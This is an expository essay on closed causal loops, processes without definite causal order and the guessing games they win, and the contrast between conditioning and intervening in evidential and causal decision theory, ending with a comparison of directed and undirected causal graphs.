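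Suppose an agent will make a hundred yes-or-no choices, each by tossing a coin. Before the first toss, an infallible predictor writes down one bit, b, which is 1 if the choices will satisfy every condition on a long list. A typical condition might be that the third or the eighth choice is yes, or the twentieth is no. If b doesn't have to come first, a simulator can toss a hundred coins, check the results against the list and write b. If b does have to come first, the simulator can toss the coins in secret, work out b, announce it and then reveal the tosses one by one, but its state must then hold all hundred choices from the beginning.

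A simulator that doesn't store the future has to compute the conditional probabilities. P(b = 1) is the share of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences that meet the list. After the simulator outputs b = 1, it has to compute what share of the sequences beginning with yes meet the list, and do the same kind of calculation at every later choice. Even deciding whether any sequence meets such a list is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. Storing a destiny avoids this only because the history can be generated in an easy order. If the world guaranteed that b = 1, so that only sequences meeting the list could occur, drawing the destiny would itself be the hard problem.

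Language models, which write text one word or fragment at a time, are chain-rule models in this sense. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that even when a model's next-step probabilities are quick to compute, exact conditioning on a property of the complete sequence can be hard. According to *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), this is because the calculation has to cover exponentially many possible continuations.

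Physical loops would make this difficulty useful for computation. Moravec imagines a box that takes an approximate answer to a problem and returns a better one. If its output goes back in time to become its input, the only consistent value is one the box can't improve, so a finished answer should appear as soon as someone switches the machine on. Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, worked out how much such a machine could compute. A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they assume that the state on the curve must be a fixed point of whatever happens along it, and that this state may be a probability distribution. Even the inverter loop then has a fixed point, because the inverter leaves the distribution unchanged when 0 and 1 each have probability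 1/2.

With such a curve, both ordinary and quantum computers could efficiently solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE, which are those a conventional computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A conventional computer without the curve can therefore simulate the loop step by step and find what Nature would have to supply, using only modest memory, though as far as anyone knows it may need an astronomical amount of time.

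### A choice supplied from outside

The chain rule applies to one complete distribution at a time, but a model with an action input has a different distribution for each action it might be given. A forward simulator has to use the same past for all of them, so it still can't make the predictor's bit b match whichever action a arrives later.

A hidden destiny doesn't help when a choice comes from outside the model. If the destiny contains a = 1 and somebody supplies a = 0, the destiny doesn't specify what happens next. The chain-rule reply therefore shows that simulators can represent correlations between the past and a choice that the model predicts, but it doesn't refute the claim about outside choices.

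Baumeler and Wolf (2015), in *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order*, make precise the question of whether any model, simulator or not, can combine outside choices with loops. One might suspect that none can, because a free agent inside a loop could always cause a contradiction. In their framework, each party sits in an isolated laboratory, receives a single input i from its surroundings, and then returns a single output o. The party is free to use any rule for getting from i to o. The rest of the world is a process that turns all the parties' outputs into their inputs. The framework doesn't assume that the parties act in any particular order, but it requires the process to give a consistent result for every combination of rules. For a deterministic process, this means that every combination must have exactly one fixed point.

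With a single party and a single bit, this requirement rules out loops. The party can follow four rules: always 0, always 1, copy and flip. If the world returns the party's own output as its input, copying has two fixed points and flipping has none. If the world returns the opposite of the output, flipping has two and copying has none. The requirement therefore allows only processes in which the input i doesn't depend on the output o, so what a lone free agent sees before it acts can't depend on what it then does. For things the agent sees, the premise that the past doesn't depend on the choice is thus a theorem, even though Baumeler and Wolf assumed nothing about time. The proof fails for things the agent doesn't see. Newcomb's predictor keeps its prediction hidden, so the agent can't copy or flip it, and b = a is consistent whichever a the agent picks.

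Yudkowsky's filter would instead achieve consistency by discarding any history in which an inhabitant of the grid was about to do something contradictory, so the remaining inhabitants are the ones whose actions happen to fit. Physicists call this kind of filtering post-selection. *Local causal consistency as a foundational principle for indefinite causal order* (2025) cites a condition that excludes its unrestricted use, namely that within a laboratory the choice of a later operation can't influence the outcome of an earlier one. Choices made under unrestricted post-selection aren't free in Baumeler and Wolf's sense, because some rules would never run.

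### A guessing game that order makes hard

If everything is classical, two parties can do no better than one. Baumeler and Wolf find that when two parties exchange bits, every process is a mixture of twelve basic ones, and in each of these at least one party receives a constant, so that party could have gone first. In *Quantum correlations with no causal order*, Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner (2011) used a guessing game to show that quantum theory allows more.

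Alice and Bob are in separate laboratories. A particle enters each laboratory once and leaves it once, and in between nothing else gets in or out. After receiving the particle, Alice tosses a coin to get a random bit a. Bob gets two random bits, b and b′. If b′ = 0, Alice has to guess b, and if b′ = 1, Bob has to guess a. Writing x for Alice's guess and y for Bob's, their chance of success is

½ [P(x = b | b′ = 0) + P(y = a | b′ = 1)].

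If the events happen in a definite order, a signal can travel in only one direction in any given run. Suppose Alice's particle leaves her laboratory before Bob's arrives. She can encode a in it, so Bob guesses correctly whenever it is his turn. Alice has no information about b and is right half the time. Their chance of success is at most ½(½ + 1) = 3/4, and the same holds if Bob goes first. Choosing the order at random doesn't help, since the average of the two cases is also at most 3/4. A limit of this kind is called a causal inequality. It depends on the assumptions that the events have places in a causal order, that the random bits correlate only with things in their own future, and that the laboratories are closed.

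Oreshkov and colleagues assume that quantum mechanics holds inside each laboratory, but they don't assume an order between the laboratories. A process matrix W describes how the laboratories are connected. If the matrix M represents what Alice does and finds, and N represents what Bob does and finds, the probability of the pair is Tr[W(M ⊗ N)], where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ⊗ combines the two matrices into one. W must give nonnegative probabilities that add up to 1 whatever Alice and Bob choose to do. This requirement plays the same role as Baumeler and Wolf's demand for exactly one fixed point.

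Some matrices that meet these conditions beat the game's limit. In the best strategy, Bob measures his particle along one axis to read Alice's bit and along a different axis to send his own, so his choice of axis affects which way the information flows. This strategy succeeds with probability (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854. *Indefinite Quantum Causality*, a review by Costa, Rubino and colleagues (2026), reports a 2025 proof that no process matrix does better.

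The numbers 3/4 and 0.854 also appear in Bell's theorem, as limits on how often players can get the required product when the CHSH inequality is turned into a game. Costa and colleagues think this coincidence is specific to one causal game. In a simpler game, Alice and Bob must each guess the other's bit in the same round, and they can win at most 1/2 of the time if their actions have a definite causal order. The best process found so far reaches about 0.62, and the proven upper limit for process matrices is about 0.76.

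### Three parties, none of them first

With three parties, quantum mechanics is unnecessary. Baumeler and Wolf give a process, found by Mateus Araújo and Adrien Feix, that connects three parties by ordinary logic:

i₁ = (not o₂) and o₃

i₂ = (not o₃) and o₁

i₃ = (not o₁) and o₂.

Every party's input depends on the outputs of the other two, so nobody can go first, and it seems that some combination of rules must produce a contradiction. The table tests two combinations. In one, all three parties copy their inputs. In the other, party 1 flips its input and the others copy theirs. The second combination would recreate the grandfather paradox in a plain ring, where each party's output goes straight to the next. For each possible set of outputs, the table gives the inputs that the process returns and the inputs that the parties must have received to produce those outputs. A fixed point is a row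 where the two sets of inputs match.

| Outputs o₁o₂o₃ | Inputs the process returns | Inputs needed if all copy | Inputs needed if party 1 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 000 | 000 (agrees) | 100 |
| 001 | 100 | 001 | 101 |
| 010 | 001 | 010 | 110 |
| 011 | 001 | 011 | 111 |
| 100 | 010 | 100 | 000 |
| 101 | 100 | 101 | 001 |
| 110 | 010 | 110 | 010 (agrees) |
| 111 | 000 | 111 | 011 |

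Each combination has exactly one fixed point. The remaining combinations can be checked without separate tables. If o₃ = 0, the equations reduce to i₁ = 0 and i₂ = o₁, so party 1 can signal to party 2 but not the reverse. If o₃ = 1, they reduce to i₂ = 0 and i₁ = not o₂, so only party 2 can signal to party 1. So whenever party 3 ignores its input and sends a constant, the other two can be put in order, and the outcome is unique. The same holds when party 1 or party 2 sends a constant, because rotating the labels leaves the equations unchanged. That leaves the combinations in which every party either copies or flips its input. Up to rotation there are four of these, with zero, one, two or three parties flipping, and each has one fixed point.

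The parties can use this process to win a game that no ordered arrangement lets them win reliably. Parties 1, 2 and 3 get random bits a₁, a₂ and a₃, and each must announce the value that the process would assign to it. Party 1, for example, must announce (not a₂) and a₃. They win only if all three are right. In any ordered arrangement, one party acts first, before learning anything about the other two bits. The correct value for that party is 1 in only a quarter of cases, so its best guess is 0, and the three win at most 3/4 of the time. They can reach 3/4 by letting the first party's bit determine which party acts next. With the process, each party sends its own bit and announces the bit it receives, and they win every time.

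This result shows that the limit on simulators comes from choices that arrive one at a time. If a simulator runs the process while real players choose as they go, it must give one player an input before the other two have handed over any output, so it can win at most 3/4 of the games. If the players instead submit complete rules for turning inputs into outputs before the simulator starts, it can avoid this limit by checking the eight rows, finding the consistent one and playing it back in any order.

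Some consistent processes are less robust than the one in the table. Consider a ring in which each party's output goes to the next party, and a coin decides whether the ring passes on all three bits unchanged or flips each of them. If everyone copies their bit, the unchanged ring has two fixed points and the flipping ring has none. If one party flips its bit, the unchanged ring has none and the flipping ring has two. With a fair coin, the average number of fixed points is always one, as Baumeler and Wolf's framework requires of random processes. If the coin favoured the unchanged ring by 51 to 49, the supposed probabilities would add up to 1.02 when everyone copied. For three parties and single bits, every consistent process is a mixture of basic ones, of which there are 710,760, and only 744 of these are deterministic. Baumeler and Wolf regard the rest as unnaturally fine-tuned. Their objection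 resembles the one against the exactly fair coin in the toy model of Bell's theorem, but it doesn't apply to the process in the table, which involves no coin.

Requiring a unique fixed point also makes loops much weaker as computers. Baumeler describes a looped circuit for finding the prime factors of a number. It takes a proposed factorisation and an extra bit, and checks the proposal. If the proposal is right, the circuit passes it on and sets the extra bit to 0. If it is wrong, the circuit flips the extra bit, so only the true factorisation can come out of the circuit unchanged. Circuits that always have one fixed point can efficiently solve exactly the problems whose answer, yes or no, always has a unique, quickly checkable proof. Computer scientists conjecture that this class doesn't include the hardest satisfiability problems, let alone all of PSPACE.

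In the three-party example, the direction of a signal between two parties depends on what the third does, so all three parties' choices together determine the order. *Unilateral determination of causal order in a cyclic process* (2025) constructs a new process in which one party's choice alone determines part of the order, and describes a game that the parties can win with certainty by using this process.

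### Whether anyone could build one

Free choice, consistency and mutual dependence are therefore compatible, and a constraint model can represent all of them together. Whether any physical system behaves this way is a separate question. General relativity has solutions with closed timelike curves, but nobody has observed one. Baumeler recounts that the physicist Kip Thorne and colleagues studied billiard balls that travel back in time and collide with their younger selves. They found that every starting position had a consistent path, but that there were infinitely many such paths. The three-party process would avoid this ambiguity, and Costa and colleagues note that one can extend it to reversible dynamics around closed timelike curves in which the parties remain free. This extension makes such a spacetime easier to describe, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

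In the laboratory, physicists have concentrated on a less exotic device called the quantum switch, and many groups have built versions of it. A control particle determines whether a second particle undergoes operation A and then B, or B and then A. If the control is in a superposition of its two states, the operations have no definite order. But the switch can't violate any causal inequality, and neither can any process in the widest class that Costa and colleagues consider to have a direct laboratory interpretation without time travel or other exotic physics.

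Adding a distant party makes it possible to violate a different inequality. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental violation of a Bell-like inequality for causal order*, put two experimenters inside a switch, a third after it, and a fourth, Bob, at a distance with a particle entangled with the control. The inequality limits the sum of the probability that the two inside win a guessing game and the probability that the other two win the CHSH game. The first probability can reach 1 only if Bob's result reveals who acted first. If a definite order already fixed that result, Bob and the third experimenter could win the CHSH game at most 3/4 of the time, so the sum would be at most 7/4. Quantum theory allows about 1.85, and the experiment exceeded 7/4 by 5.7 standard deviations.

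Guo and colleagues acknowledge two limits to this result. They used three kilometres of optical fibre to imitate Bob's distance. The more serious limit is that each laboratory inside the switch has to accept photons over an extended period, during which signals could in principle pass both ways. They rule out such signals using their knowledge of the apparatus, not the data, and they expect any version built in ordinary spacetime to have this loophole.

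The loophole reflects a disagreement about what counts as one event. Costa and colleagues accept that every such experiment so far can be described as a quantum state evolving forward in time. Critics conclude that the experiments only simulate an indefinite order, because each operation takes place at two possible times and so should count as two events. Defenders reply that a counter attached to each device would register a single use. In *Existence of processes violating causal inequalities on time-delocalised subsystems*, Wechs, Branciard and Oreshkov (2023) extend the defenders' approach to processes that do violate causal inequalities. They let the system a party acts on be spread over several times. A forward simulator of the whole apparatus would then be accurate, even though the operations, counted as single events, had no order.

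## Conditioning on a choice and setting it from outside

In the guessing games, the players choose from outside the model while it runs. A simulator can instead predict the choice, as the simulator with the hidden bit d does. The agent can then suppose a choice either by conditioning or by intervening, and the two methods can lead it to opposite choices.

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a hidden state s influences both the agent's act a and the outcome e. For a single decision,

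P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a).

To condition on an act, we divide the joint probability by P(a) and sum over the hidden states. Since P(s)P(a | s)/P(a) equals P(s | a), this gives

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a).

To intervene, we use the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It applies to a causal graph, in which arrows run to each variable from its direct causes and each variable has a factor, its probability given those causes. Setting a variable from outside means deleting its own factor and putting the chosen value into every other factor that mentions it. Here the factor P(a | s) disappears, so

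P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s).

The only difference is whether each hidden state s is weighted by P(s | a) or P(s). In both cases s comes first, then a, then e, so the order in time doesn't explain why the correlation disappears.

### Two boxes and a kitten

In Newcomb's problem, let s be the contents of the opaque box, and suppose that the box is full half the time and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. (The arrow from s to a stands in for the agent's disposition, which influenced both the contents and the act.) A thousand runs of the simulator would typically come out like this:

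| Act | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes one box | 495 runs | 5 runs |
| Takes both boxes | 5 runs | 495 runs |

Conditioning on taking one box keeps only the first row. The box is full in 495 of those 500 runs, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Conditioning on taking both keeps only the second row, where the box is full in 5 of 500 runs, so the expected payoff is $10,000 plus the certain $1,000, or $11,000. Intervening keeps all 1,000 runs and overwrites the act in each, leaving the boxes as they were. The box is full in 500 of these runs, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. If the box were full with a different probability p, the expected payoffs would be $1,000,000p and $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the advantage of taking both is always $1,000.

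The two methods disagree even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If its accuracy is q, conditioning favours one box when 1,000,000q is greater than 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q), that is, when q is above 50.05 per cent.

Conditioning looks worse in the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes people attracted to cats and has unpleasant side effects. Half the population is infected. When handed a kitten, 80 per cent of infected people pet it, compared with 20 per cent of healthy people. Petting adds 1 to a person's utility and infection subtracts 10.

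| Act | Value by conditioning | Value by intervening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pet the kitten | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Leave it alone | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

EDT recommends leaving the kitten alone. But petting doesn't cause infection, so someone who refrains seems to give up a pleasure for nothing.

Everitt and colleagues think that a decision theory should be judged by whether its followers win. They count taking one box and petting the kitten as the winning moves, and conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer. Their standard doesn't quite support this. People who take one box are richer on average than those who take both, but people who leave the kitten alone are also better off on average than those who pet it. The two problems have the same causal graph, so any difference between them must come from something other than the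 graph.

In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) suggests imagining that we face Newcomb's boxes over and over with play money, choosing however we like. With a good enough predictor, the box is full every time we take it alone. Carlsmith applies the same test to the smoking lesion, an older problem with the same structure as the kitten case. In the kitten version, we are born over and over into a population in which half the people are infected, and we decide never to pet kittens. If the correlation held, we would have the parasite in only a fifth of those lives, which contradicts the base rate of a half. Either our choices control the infection after all, in which case refraining isn't so foolish, or the correlation breaks down when people choose at will. Carlsmith expects it would also break down in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

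Much therefore depends on whether P(a | s) applies to the deliberating agent. A survey of people who pet kittens on impulse may be of little use for predicting what someone working through these formulas will do.

### What an intervention is supposed to be

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed that the two theories share a rule, which tells the agent to work out what is probable given its option. Evidential theorists take the option to be the act itself, while causal theorists take it to be an intervention that brings the act about. Stern reports in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek saw this as a disagreement about the causal processes behind decisions, not about rationality. On that reading, the premise that the choice enters from outside is a factual claim about agents.

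In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern explains how an intervention works using the example of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. The intervention is an extra cause of smoking that doesn't depend on the gene and overrides its influence. Learning that the intervention has occurred therefore gives the agent no evidence about the gene, provided the agent doesn't already know whether it will smoke.

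Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that such causes always exist. A predictor might be fallible only because it has incomplete evidence about an agent whose make-up fully determines its choice. The agent's act then has no outside cause, yet the agent still has to decide, as a robot running a deterministic program does. Even when an outside cause exists, it may be unsuitable because the agent doesn't control it. For example, random electrical fluctuations in the muscles that sometimes make an agent take one box count as interventions in the technical sense.

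He also develops a numerical objection from Stern's earlier work. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. An intervention and a later outcome each have a 90 per cent chance on the first hypothesis and a 10 per cent chance on the second, and the two events are independent on both. Learning that the intervention occurred raises the agent's credence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the outcome then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Conditioning on an intervention can therefore bring back the kind of spurious correlation it was meant to remove.

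Schwarz's remedy is an older version of CDT, due to the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The agent lists the hypotheses K about how outcomes depend on its acts, calculates the value of an act under each, and averages these values, weighted by its present credences P(K), which it doesn't update on the act. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses are "full" and "empty", and the calculation is the same as the one with P(s) above. This version needs no outside cause, and the choice is "outside" only in the sense that the agent doesn't treat it as evidence about K.

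The result then depends on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can replace any model of this kind with one that has a single hidden state and gives every sequence of acts and experiences the same probability. In Newcomb's problem, the replacement would give an agent who takes one box a 99 per cent chance of finding a million dollars, without representing what was in the box beforehand. EDT gives the same advice in both models, but CDT recommends taking both boxes in the original and one box in the replacement, because the correlation now looks like an effect of the act. Everitt and colleagues consider what belongs in the hidden state an open question.

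A simulator with an action input can therefore include the correlation if it determines the box's contents after receiving the choice, since the agent doesn't see them until then. We can't work out what an intervention would do from a constraint model that only assigns weights to histories of acts and experiences, because the do-operator also needs a causal graph.

An act can even be correlated with an earlier fact when the two have no common cause. In Stern's example, two separate genes cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Muggsy is short and dislikes smoking. Abstaining would be some evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, which would make the cancer gene a more likely explanation of his shortness. EDT can therefore recommend smoking, even though smoking does no good. The correlation exists only because Muggsy conditions on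 being short.

A letter can have the same effect. In XOR blackmail, an honest and accurate predictor writes to a homeowner if the homeowner either has termites, which would cost a million dollars, or will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, but not both. Given the letter, paying means there are no termites, so an agent following EDT pays. Termites and willingness to pay were unrelated until the letter arrived. Carlsmith, who is unsure about the smoking lesion, finds this case close to decisive against EDT.

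### Choices in sequence

An agent that acts many times can condition on its next act alone or on its whole remaining policy, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two evidential theories on this basis. Under action-evidential theory, the agent predicts its next experience from the record so far and its next act. Under policy-evidential theory, it predicts that experience from the record so far and its remaining policy, keeping only the histories in which every act from now until the end of its life fits the policy. It uses acts it hasn't yet performed as evidence about what will happen before them, because future acts carry information about the hidden state just as the next one does.

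CDT has only one extension, because intervening on all the future acts gives the same prediction for the next experience as intervening on the next act alone. Intervening on the future acts deletes all their factors, so none of these acts affects the probabilities of the hidden states, and the factors for later experiences sum to 1. But the causal agent treats past acts as ordinary evidence, so if it pets the kitten it will afterwards put its chance of infection at 80 per cent, although it ignored that evidence while deciding.

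In one example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate either way. The values, in dollars, are:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
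| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The theories disagree about the first row because an agent that has seen the contents can't learn anything more about them from its next act. Policy-evidential theory evaluates the plan before the agent looks, and agents that take one box whatever they see have nearly always found it full. But an agent following either evidential theory would abandon this plan after looking, since taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more. Under both theories the agent can choose only plans it will carry out, so it chooses not to look and turns down free information. The causal agent doesn't care whether it looks.

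In another example, before the predictor makes its prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs because signing causes the predictor to expect it to take one box, and it ends up with $700,000. The evidential agents refuse because they will take one box anyway and expect $990,000.

A sequential version of the kitten problem is meant to separate the two evidential theories. Half the agents are infected, and a doctor can cure them for a fee of 4. Of the agents who skip the doctor, every healthy one meets a kitten but only a fifth of the infected ones do. An agent following action-evidential theory values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it pays the fee. An agent following policy-evidential theory also counts that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping at −3.5 and stays home.

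These numbers depend on an artefact of the model, which makes every agent act twice. An infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a second, meaningless choice, which fits the policy only half the time. If such agents had no second choice, policy-evidential theory would value skipping at −5.1 and would recommend the doctor too. An agent that never meets a kitten can't violate a policy about kittens, so the histories that fit the policy would include slightly more infected agents than healthy ones. The underlying difficulty is that a history records what an agent did, not what it would have done. If we could learn directly that an agent would leave a kitten alone, its chance of infection would fall to 20 per cent, and it would lose only 2 on average by skipping the doctor.

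### Agents that know their own inclinations

A defender of EDT can say that the original kitten problem leaves out what the agent knows about itself. Suppose the parasite works by producing an urge to pet kittens, which 80 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of healthy people feel, and that petting is correlated with infection only through this urge. Someone who notices the urge already has an 80 per cent chance of being infected, whatever they do next. Petting is then worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and refraining is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so an agent that conditions on its choice will pet the kitten. The urge screens off the infection from the act, which means that once the agent knows about the urge, the act is no further evidence of infection. This argument is called the tickle defence, and the "tickle" is any inner sign of the hidden state.

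Carlsmith takes an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which someone wakes up with no working clock and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are often already late, but many of them run because they know they are late. For someone who doesn't know the time, running is no further evidence of being late.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces a more general version of this defence to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Eells argued that any hidden cause of a rational agent's choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has all the information its act could provide, and EDT will agree with CDT. Everitt and colleagues prove a limiting case, that conditioning on the next act and intervening on it give the same result if only one hidden state is possible. On this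 defence, an agent with enough self-knowledge would take both boxes, which is a drawback for anyone who likes EDT because it takes one.

An agent might also never become certain of what it will choose. In a model that Huttegger takes from Skyrms, the agent begins unsure and keeps shifting its confidence towards whichever act currently looks better. Let x be its probability of taking both boxes, and let g be the difference that its choice makes to the probability of a full box. One box looks better by 1,000,000g − 1,000 dollars. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. In an invented example where g = 3.2x(1 − x), the advantage of one box vanishes when x is about 0.0003. x approaches this value from almost any starting point, so the agent becomes nearly, but never completely, certain that it will take one box.

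Huttegger avoids this result by letting g shrink as the agent learns about its inclinations, rather than tying g to x. Deliberation then always ends with the agent taking both boxes. But *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) shows that the reconciliation doesn't extend neatly to unstable decisions. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in and waits there, so leaning towards either city makes the other look safer. Huttegger's method gives no definite answer to this problem under a plausible account of what the agent learns about itself.

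The tickle defence works best when the agent can see everything that influences its choice. Carlsmith mentions a version of the smoking lesion in which the lesion acts by changing the agent's values and the agent doesn't know its own values. Conditioning still gives the unattractive answer in that case.

### Acts that the agent is sure it won't perform

The formula for intervening doesn't contain P(a), so it avoids the division by zero that makes conditioning on an act of probability zero undefined. It does require P(e | s, a), even for combinations that never occur, but a causal model specifies those factors directly, so they needn't be inferred from histories.

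Everitt and colleagues require every act to have some positive probability, which makes the division possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it take the amount it decided against, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it will take $1. If it were to take $100, a cosmic ray would be the most likely explanation, so taking $100 looks like a loss of $900. The agent therefore takes $1, as it expected. If rays strike one time in a million, this happens whenever the agent thinks its probability of deciding on $100 is below about nine in a million.

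*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a forum post from 2018, avoids the trap by conditioning on the attempt instead of the final act. The post calculates that trying to take $100 is better as long as rays strike less than half the time. This helps with cosmic rays, but an agent could also be certain which attempt it will make. Huttegger, whose model runs into the same division by zero, fills the gap with the limit of the values at nearby positive probabilities. In the cosmic ray problem, that limit would be the misleading answer. (Infra-Bayesianism, which replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, handles impossible acts differently.)

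Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its own acts. Blackwell (2023) gives one reason for caution in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*. We often measure a person's beliefs by the bets they accept, but someone who can bet on their own acts will choose the bet with the highest prize and then do whatever wins it, so their bets don't show what they expected to do. EDT could do without such probabilities because it needs only P(e | a), which one could treat as basic, but a joint model requires them because it includes P(a).

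### Whether a fixed past should guide the choice

Defenders of CDT can grant that conditioning is well defined and still think it is the wrong way to evaluate a choice. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, presents the case for it. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would say that taking both boxes will leave you richer, whatever the box contains. If people who take one box end up with more money, that is because the predictor gave them better options. An agent following CDT also pets the kitten and ignores the termite letter.

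Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, replies with a case that has no predictor. Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the laws and the state of the world millions of years ago together determined that she would take Bet 2.

| Bet | If P is true | If P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
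| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar, and if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar. But Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not P is true, and nothing she does now can cause P to be true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. It does so because the standard way to suppose a different choice keeps the past as it was and inserts a small violation of the laws just before the act. In the first row of the particle table, the middle position changed in the same way while the starting point stayed the same.

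Carlsmith's main case is a twin prisoner's dilemma between perfect copies of a deterministic program that receive identical inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. If a causal agent is 99 per cent sure that its copy will keep the thousand, it values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000, so it keeps the thousand. But if it sent the million, its copy would certainly do the same, and each would receive a million. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graphs leave out this logical link between two runs of one program. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory adds a node for the shared computation.

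A causal agent has one way to get the million in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might be the simulation, in which case its choice causes the box to be full. Carlsmith considers an agent that thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being the simulation, expects both versions of itself to take one box, and cares only about the real version's money. For a causal agent, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking both is worth $495,505. But if each version cares only about itself, the causal agent takes both boxes again. The argument also doesn't help with the twins.

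Causal theorists have offered several answers to Ahmed. Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* that the problem arises because the past and the laws are both outside our causal control but together entail what we will do, so we can't hold both fixed and vary the choice. One answer, which Schwarz's discussion of Ahmed's book takes from Cian Dorr, is to hold the laws fixed and accept that the distant past would have been different if we had chosen differently. A version of CDT based on such conditionals recommends Bet 2. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, instead develops conditionals on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* also attributes the problem to the standard theory of conditionals, and its remedies include adding impossible worlds to that theory.

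A good repair should still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is hard to arrange. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) asks two questions. Must someone who is confident of a deterministic theory, and who wants only to speak the truth, say that the theory is true? And must someone facing Newcomb's boxes take both? A causal theorist wants to answer yes to both, but as Fusco summarises the challenge, no single way of supposing an act can give both answers when the payoffs in Newcomb's problem depend on the same laws. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) replies that the agent's probabilities shift as it comes to expect its own decision, so it needn't apply the same kind of supposition to the same starting beliefs in both problems.

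These cases challenge CDT more than Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor does. Ten of the thousand simulated runs contained a wrong prediction, so a causal agent is considering a possible outcome when it imagines taking both boxes and finding the million. Suzie can't win $10 on Bet 1, and the perfect copies can't choose differently, yet CDT counts both possibilities in its averages. A causal theorist can answer that, under determinism, the past and the laws rule out every option except the one the agent actually takes, so any comparison of options has to change either the past, as EDT does, or the laws, as standard CDT does.

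## Causal graphs with cycles, constraints and shared computations

The causal graphs in the last section had arrows and no loops. Other graphs have loops, undirected edges, or extra nodes for constraints and computations. They differ in which dependencies they can express and in what happens to those dependencies when an agent sets a variable from outside.

### Arrows and lines

A directed acyclic graph has a node for each variable and arrows between nodes, and no route along the arrows leads back to where it began. The variables with arrows into x are the parents of x. The probability of a complete assignment of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

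P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

This is equivalent to the Markov condition: once we know a variable's parents, only variables downstream from it can give us further information about it. The arrows need not stand for causes, but in a causal graph they do, and the do-operator applies.

An undirected graph joins variables with lines that have no arrows. To get the probability of a history, we multiply a set of weights, each depending only on variables that are all joined to one another, and divide by the total over all histories. The graph is therefore a constraint model in which the weight w(h) of a history is a product of local weights. (A factor graph draws each of these local weights as an extra node, joined to the variables it depends on.) Two variables are independent given some others if every path between them passes through at least one of those others.

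Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, sit around a square table, and each holds opinion 0 or 1. Each pair of neighbours contributes a weight of 2 if they agree and 1 if they disagree. Once we know the opinions of B and D, learning A's opinion doesn't help us guess C's, because no weight involves both A and C. Likewise, B and D are independent given A and C.

No directed acyclic graph expresses exactly these two independences. If each of the four lines becomes an arrow and the arrows don't form a loop, somebody must have two incoming arrows. If that person is A, with arrows from B and D, the graph implies either that B and D are independent given C or that they are independent outright, depending on how the other two arrows point. Neither is true. For example, when C's opinion is 0, the probability that D's is also 0 is 71 per cent if B's is 0 and 62 per cent if B's is 1.

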